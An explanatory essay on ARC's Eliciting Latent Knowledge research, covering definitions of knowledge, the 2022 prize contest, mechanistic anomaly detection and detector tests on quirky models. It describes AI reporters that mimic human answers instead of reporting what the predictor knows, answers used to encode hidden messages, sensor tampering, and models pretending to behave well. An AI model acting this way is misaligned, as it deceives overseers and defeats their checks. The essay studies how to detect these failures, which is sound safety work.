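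The predictor considers possible histories of the grid, discards those that don't fit the observations, and predicts from the rest. The humans think in terms of objects, such as type D, which has size 5 and moves diagonally. They also have catch-all categories, "active" and "stable", for patterns they find confusing.

Each familiar object is in fact an exact pattern of cells. If someone asks how likely it is that a D is at a given place and time, the direct translator adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which that pattern is there:

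P(D at this place and time) = sum of P(history) over histories with D's cell pattern at this place and time

The human simulator instead works out the block totals for each history and reports what a human would infer from them. In this example, we can say which answer is right without a theory of meaning. The example also shows precisely why a complexity penalty can favour the human simulator. The translator has to store every cell of each pattern, so its size grows in proportion to the size of the objects, while the human's rules for how objects behave grow more slowly.

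The translation is clear because the objects in the example are, by stipulation, cell patterns. What the translator should look for is less clear when someone asks whether a region is "active", a word the inhabitants use when they don't know what they are looking at. Real human concepts may often be more like "active" than like D.

### Is the definition the hard part?

Some researchers think the report puts off the central problem. Abram Demski's *ELK Thought Dump* (2022), a set of notes connecting ELK to philosophy, describes the report's concept of knowledge as nebulous and suggests that a solution may have to rely on a definition. Demski starts from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account, in which a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, they would not believe it if it were false, and they would believe it if it were true.

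Demski interprets "would" as a matter of conditional probability. Suppose a predictor sees someone push the first domino in a row and concludes that the last one will fall. If someone had reached in to hold up the last domino, the predictor would still have expected it to fall, because nothing it saw would have changed. A strictly counterfactual reading therefore implies that the predictor never knew the domino would fall, which seems wrong. Demski instead looks for a high correlation between a fact and the reporter's stating it. The same choice between readings affects ARC's seventh criterion, which leaves its counterfactual unspecified.

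But the human simulator's answers also correlate perfectly with the truth on easy training questions. Demski warns that the correlation has to hold after deployment, when nobody can check it directly. He proposes using one probability model that covers both the predictor's computation and events described in human terms, and calculating how likely each event is given the computation. Such a model would already have to include how unfamiliar concepts relate to human ones. Demski acknowledges that this requires solving a translation problem first, and values the proposal mainly as a target for other methods to approximate.

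The report's general position covers this objection. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says in footnote 15 that a better philosophical account of translation might be one route to a solution, but that it isn't clear a solution needs one.

A few months before the report came out, Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, introduced a series of posts that tried to define knowledge as a growing match between a "map" and the world. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, summarized the four attempts and their failures in a comment:

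| Knowledge accumulates when... | Problem |
|---|---|
| the map comes to look more like the world | A map stored as zeros and ones looks nothing like a coastline |
| the map carries more information about the world | Light falling on a rock leaves information in it about everything nearby |
| the map's digital states carry more such information | A video camera that never stops recording would know more than a person |
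| actions become better fitted to the surroundings | A ship that charts a coast and sinks before anyone uses the chart would have learned nothing |

ARC's criteria avoid counting the rock and the camera as having knowledge, because they require a correlation that improves the model's predictions. That requirement also makes the ship a difficult case. A predictor that tracked the diamond but never used the result in its forecasts would fail the sixth criterion. ARC can reply that the criteria aren't necessary conditions, but then they don't help anyone decide such a case. Flint wanted a definition that would cover it. If a robot vacuum cleaner is building a sophisticated model of human psychology, its owner would want to know before it acts on that model, without relying on its own reports.

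Christiano had also tried to make the notion precise in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). The paper is about when a question-answering system is at least as well informed as some other computation, which requires a way to say what a computation believes. One way is to assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer its beliefs from its moves. Another is to look at how a computation's output depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327 and would have output 0 had that number been composite, we might say that it knows the number is prime. Christiano isn't sure that this can be made precise, since it means imagining that arithmetic were different.

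The post doesn't choose between these methods. It requires the question-answering system to do better than the beliefs that *any* reasonable method would ascribe. One set of beliefs, E₁, "dominates" another, E₂, from the standpoint of a third set, E, if

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets. In other words, someone with beliefs E who learns that E₁ puts a probability at 90% and E₂ puts it at 20% should still expect 90% to be about right. "Reasonable" stays informal. Christiano's guide is that the method of ascribing beliefs shouldn't itself do the hard work, and the post says outright that he has "no idea how to define knowledge or justified belief".

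The ELK report's informal approach followed a serious attempt at a formal definition. *Towards formalizing universality* and the ELK report both avoid having to say exactly where knowledge begins, but in opposite ways. The first ascribes beliefs generously, so that the overseer has to match anything the computation might know, while the ELK report counts a failure only when the knowledge is beyond dispute.

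For language models, there are definitions that researchers can measure. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues, in *Inside-Out* (2025), take a factual question, pair each correct answer with each incorrect one, and define the model's knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

K = (pairs with the correct answer ranked higher) / (all pairs)

This is essentially the AUROC described earlier, calculated for one question at a time. Answers can be scored using the probabilities the model gives to their words, or using a probe on its internal activations. When the probe does better, Gekhman and colleagues say the model has hidden knowledge. Across three language models, the average relative gap was 40%.

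Their questions meet ARC's first two criteria, since they are about facts in the world and their answers clearly differ. The probe finds a correlation between the model's internals and the truth, which is half of the sixth criterion. It doesn't show that the model uses this correlation to make better predictions, and the measure doesn't address the seventh criterion. Like the experiments with quirky models, the measure also needs an answer key.

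Christiano and colleagues describe a related difficulty when they compare ELK with interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. If a single neuron represented the diamond, researchers could more or less read off the answer. In the hard cases, a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the network's internals, and finding that function might take a reporter more complex than the predictor. A reporter that complex could make up the structure researchers were looking for.

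## How the prize contest and ARC's later posts handled the definition

In January and February 2022, ARC invited the public to take the builder's role from the report and propose strategies for eliciting latent knowledge. *Prizes for ELK proposals* announced awards of $5,000 to $50,000.

### What an entry had to do

ARC listed the features that had made earlier methods fail and required each proposal to work in a world with all of them at once. In such a world, the human's net is far simpler than the predictor's, honest translation can take any amount of computation, and some tampering is so thorough that no later experiment would expose it. Entrants could also argue that some of these features were impossible or contradicted one another.

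A proposal could win a prize without solving ELK. It earned at least $5,000 if the breaker needed something new to defeat it. The full $50,000 was for a proposal that ARC hadn't considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. Whenever ARC posted a counterexample to an entry, later entries had to survive it too.

ARC told entrants that ELK concerns questions whose answers the model knows, but it didn't tell them how to determine what a model knows. In the rules, it instead asked them to assume that the predictor's net and the human's both reflect an underlying reality, and that one can be mapped onto the other, which it called "direct translation". Under this assumption, entrants didn't need a definition of knowledge. The model knows whatever the direct translator would report, and a training method works if it produces the direct translator. The assumption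 excludes cases where the right translation is unclear, such as the word "active" in the Game of Life example.

### Properties meant to pick out the direct translator

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000, and most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered.

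A popular idea was to reward the reporter for being useful to another AI. In the most common version, a second model uses the reporter's answers to guess the predictor's activations, and the reporter's reward depends on how accurate the guesses are. Honest answers should earn a high reward because they put what the predictor has inferred into a simple, usable form.

But a reporter can also be useful by sending coded messages. If there are ten yes-or-no questions that the human can't answer, the reporter can use its answers to encode any of 1,024 messages about the predictor's state, and the second model can learn the code. The reporter then earns a high reward even though the owner learns nothing about the vault from its answers. It can also hide information in its choice of words.

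Better versions of the proposal require short, consistent answers. The reporter then has to hide its message in its choice of a whole story that a human would believe, which may be too hard to compute. But the consistency checks may not constrain some details, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. And whenever a human thinks tampering is possible, the reporter can use its answer about tampering to encode part of the message.

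ARC gave only an honourable mention to a proposal that the simple codes defeat, because it thinks those codes are essentially always available. It gave prizes to the better versions, which the breaker can defeat only by also assuming that a reporter can easily encode information in a believable story. ARC warned that its judgments were often fuzzy and that missing a prize wasn't a consistent sign of a proposal's value.

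According to Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, Sam Marks received $20,000, more than anyone else in that round, for proposing that the reporter should be continuous. For example, a thief might commit ten robberies, each time hiding the theft behind a screen showing a picture of the diamond. The screen takes a second to go up in the first robbery, half a second in the next, and so on, until in the tenth it goes up between two frames of video. Very little changes in the vault between the ninth robbery and the tenth, so the direct translator's answers barely change. But the human simulator reports a theft in each of the first nine robberies and then reports that the diamond is safe in the tenth. Training could therefore penalize a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only a little.

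The counterexample is a predictor whose internal state can change only slightly when the world it represents changes a lot. If it stores its beliefs as a list of sentences, adding the word "not" to one of them can change its belief about whether the diamond is in the building. An honest reporter's answers then have to change abruptly in response to a small change in the predictor's state, and a human simulator's answers may change more smoothly.

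Other entrants suggested making the predictor more powerful in small steps, and training a new reporter at each step with a penalty on how much it changes:

loss for the new reporter = error on the questions + λ × size of the change from the old reporter

For a simple enough predictor, translation may be the easiest way to answer questions, so the first reporter could well be honest. After that, adjusting an honest reporter slightly should be easier than replacing it with a human simulator. The Alignment Research Center compares this to a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system honest early in training will stay honest.

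But a predictor may learn a second way to model the world. In the Game of Life, for example, a predictor that tracks individual cells might also start tracking gliders, which are patterns that travel across the grid, and average the two forecasts. Even if the new method starts with a tiny weight in the average, an honest reporter needs an entirely new dictionary to translate it. Adding a human simulator for that part alone may be simpler. The reporter would then be honest about only some facts, depending on how the predictor represented them.

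### From "does it know?" to "is this for the normal reason?"

ARC's own favourite strategy was to examine the "reasons" for consistency. Both reporters give consistent answers, so neither would say that the diamond is both in a robber's pack and on the pedestal. The direct translator is consistent because the predictor's state describes a single course of events, whereas the human simulator is consistent because it runs a human's inference, which would produce a coherent story from almost any footage. A method that could detect this difference could reject the simulator even if all its training answers were right.

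Within a year of the report, ARC was working almost entirely on this approach. Its November 2022 post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, in which Christiano describes joint work with Xu, applies the approach directly to the predictor.

The method starts with trusted examples, in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. In the predictor's forecasts for these examples, millions of pixels form a diamond, different cameras show it from matching angles, and it hardly changes over time. The next step is to find an explanation, called π, of this very specific pattern. π has to show how the network's weights turn these inputs into these forecasts, so it isn't enough to point out that training rewarded accurate forecasts. If the predictor simulates physics, π might describe photons bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms and reaching the camera.

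The predictor then forecasts a diamond for a new plan, and the test is whether π accounts for this forecast too. Suppose a robber swaps in a fake between two frames. The picture stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, so the part of π about a stable arrangement of atoms doesn't apply. Even an atom-for-atom replica would fail the test. Normally the atoms stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but the swap is an enormous disturbance that the robber engineered to leave everything looking the same. The test therefore settles the case of the pixel-perfect fake, which ARC's seventh criterion for knowledge left unclear.

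To state the problem generally, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses a function f that runs the model and measures something about its output, such as the probability the model gives to the camera showing a diamond. ARC wants to explain the difference f(x*) − E[f], where x* is the new input and E[f] is the average of f over the trusted examples. It asks how much of this difference comes from the mechanisms that make f vary among the trusted examples.

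The toy vault from the beginning gives a simple illustration. If the trusted examples all involve locking the door, E[f] is 0.90. For the complicated plan, f(x*) is 0.955. The difference is only 0.055, which looks harmless. But the normal mechanism, a working camera pointed at a real diamond, now contributes just 0.005, while tampering contributes 0.95:

f(x*) − E[f] = 0.955 − 0.90 = (0.005 − 0.90) + 0.95 = 0.055

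A detector that looked only for unusual outputs would probably miss this, because 0.955 isn't an unusual value. In a real network, the different reasons wouldn't add up so neatly.

The trusted examples may also contain a little undetected tampering. ARC therefore chooses a small number ε that is larger than the share of the pattern that bad reasons could account for. It then considers every part of π that explains at least 1 − ε of the pattern on the trusted examples. If any of these parts does not explain the new forecast, the method treats the forecast as suspicious.

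For example, suppose real diamonds account for 99.99% of the pattern and camera faults for 0.01%, and ε is 0.1%. π still explains enough of the pattern without the camera faults, so the method flags any forecast that depends on one. This caution also causes some false alarms. If a billion equally important mechanisms keep diamonds in view and ε is one in a billion, the method treats any one of those mechanisms as it would treat tampering.

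None of these steps requires anyone to decide what the model knows. The crude predictor discussed earlier has two hundred separate rules for disabled cameras, and ARC's criteria didn't settle whether those rules amounted to a concept of tampering. The new test doesn't depend on the answer, because the rules play no part in the trusted forecasts. π can therefore omit them, and the method flags any forecast that relies on one. However, a predictor that used the single rule "the picture stays the same" for both real and doctored footage might pass.

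In the comments on the Alignment Forum version of *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Ramana Kumar, a winner of the contest, objected that ARC had made its approach unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a predictor that knows the diamond is gone even though the normal explanation still applies. Kumar argued that ARC was in effect defining knowledge so that this couldn't happen.

Christiano replied that the approach makes a real claim about knowledge, namely that if every small explanation of the trusted forecasts also covers the new one, the model doesn't know that anything odd is happening. He said people could look for cases where this seems wrong in the ordinary sense of "know". They could also skip the word, which he called "just an intuitive waypoint", and look for a model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with sensors without any explanation distinguishing this from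 normal operation. Neither he nor Kumar had a concrete example of such a case.

### What counts as an explanation

The approach now depends on the word "explanation", which ARC couldn't define either. Requiring a proof would be too strict, since nobody expects to prove that a complicated network will keep track of a diamond. ARC wanted something closer to the informal arguments that mathematicians find convincing before they have a proof.

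ARC's paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence* aims to make precise what ARC calls heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. A standard example is estimating how many pairs of primes differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Roughly one in ln n numbers near n is prime. If the primality of n and of n + 2 were independent, both would be prime about once in (ln n)², and adding this up over all n gives an estimate of infinitely many pairs. Pointing out a connection can improve the estimate, for instance that if n is odd then so is n + 2.

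Telling one mechanism from another also has to be feasible. Christiano's example is a primality test that checks whether xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes, but so do a few other numbers, such as 561, by what looks like coincidence. A small change to the test rules out these numbers. In every case he knew of with two clearly different mechanisms, there was an efficient way to tell them apart, but he had no general argument that there always would be.

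### Good plans that work for unusual reasons

Suppose nobody tries to rob the vault in any of the trusted examples. If a robber later tries and the vault stops him with a new defence, the diamond stays on camera for a reason that is absent from those examples. The method may flag this as readily as it flags a doctored camera.

Vaniver, a commenter on the post, argued that most important uses of AI would produce results that don't happen "for the normal reason." For example, a new drug can't cure a patient for the normal reason if nothing has ever cured that cancer. Christiano replied that the patient should *appear on camera* for the normal reason but doesn't have to *remain healthy* for the normal reason.

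To distinguish a safe diamond from sensor tampering, ARC suggested adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. Whether nobody attacks or the vault defeats the attacker, the camera and the plate both look right because the diamond is safe. If a thief tampers with both, they agree for some other reason. The method would therefore trace the causes of the two readings back to the point where they first meet, and treat that point as "the diamond is safe". ARC had mostly set this idea aside until it knew more about how explanations would work. Christiano was more confident in the research direction than in this strategy. He thought that if the whole approach failed, it would most likely be because ARC couldn't define explanations or couldn't find them.

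### A former researcher's doubts

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), by a researcher who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, is pessimistic on both points. The author worries most that some behaviour has no explanation inside the model. For example, a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and there is no deeper reason in its weights. But if an explanation can include that as a brute fact, it might also include "the model behaves well when asked to" as one, and fail to reveal that a model is only pretending.

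The search for explanations would also have limited resources. A model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing that gravity explains both. A search that rewards deep explanations could use up its resources rediscovering Newton's physics and never reach the parts of the network that matter for safety. The author concludes that the search would probably have to focus on what the AI knows, but worries that this may not make sense. If the search does need that focus, ARC hasn't avoided the problem of defining knowledge, because it needs some account of what the model knows to find the normal reason.

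In a 2026 comment replying to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, ARC gives up part of its earlier plan. It now hopes to explain everything about a purely computational system, and to accept brute facts only about data from outside that system. It would also prefer simple facts, such as the regularity that "Obama" follows "Barack". The fact that "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts shouldn't select it. ARC acknowledges that these changes make the programme look much more ambitious.

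### Testing anomaly detection on quirky models

Researchers can already test simpler kinds of anomaly detection on real networks. Johnston and colleagues used quirky models, which answer correctly for some names and follow a faulty rule for others. They trained detectors on the easiest quarter of the questions, with names for which the model answers correctly. They then tested whether the detectors could recognise names that trigger the faulty rule, using new names and the hardest quarter of the questions. Many of the detectors measure how far a new input's activations are from those of the trusted examples.

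The table gives the average AUROC of the best detector for each model.

| What the detector could learn from | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted examples only | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Trusted examples and unlabelled test examples | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The first row is closer to the SmartVault's situation, where the owner needs to catch tampering the first time it happens. Scores also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show, and no detector worked well on every model and task. On most of the arithmetic tasks, the best detectors scored a perfect 1.000, but on questions about city populations, the detectors for Llama averaged 0.494, no better than guessing, even though Llama had learned to treat the two kinds of name differently.

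Mistral's best detector scored 0.926 even on questions where the faulty rule happens to give the right answer. This is encouraging because ARC's approach depends on detecting how a model reached its answer when the answer looks normal. But the detector may have been responding to the kind of name in the prompt rather than the rule the model used.

These detectors look for statistical outliers and don't use explanations in ARC's sense, so the results are better evidence about simpler versions of the idea than about ARC's own. In 2022 ARC had recommended anomaly detection for experiments partly because existing models presented hard cases of anomaly detection but not of ELK.

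### Where ELK stands in ARC's research

By 2024 ARC had dropped most of the methods in the original report. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes them as mostly "alternatives that we are no longer pursuing". *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes ARC's focus as combining interpretability with formal verification, which means proving that a system will behave as required. ARC wanted to do this kind of checking with mathematical explanations of networks, and solving ELK had become one of the uses it hoped to make of them.

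Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he describes a plan to explain how networks behave in training, use the explanations to predict how the networks will behave elsewhere, and use the predictions to define a better loss function. The idea behind the 2022 post, defining a loss in terms of what *causes* the patterns people observe, appears only in a footnote. ARC hasn't spent much time on that idea recently, because Christiano expects finding explanations to be the main bottleneck. ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks it works on.

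Replying in the comments on *Returning to ARC*, ARC says it is starting with computations, where the thing to explain has a precise definition, and will then move on to things people can observe. ARC calls the problem of how to refer to something like the presence of a diamond "philosophically tangled", and would like to define that presence as whatever causes certain patterns in the observations. It says its ideas about this are "far from a complete story".

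In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would either be much closer to solving ELK or understand much better what makes it difficult. They had no solution by then, but they had a more specific account of the difficulty, which was how to define explanations and find them. The second half of the forecast therefore arguably came true.

In 2026 Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to explain networks and predict their behaviour, and they don't include finding a way to refer to the diamond. They depend on the assumption that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training the network to do it, which Christiano thinks is less than 50% likely to be true. He thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant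 chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months.
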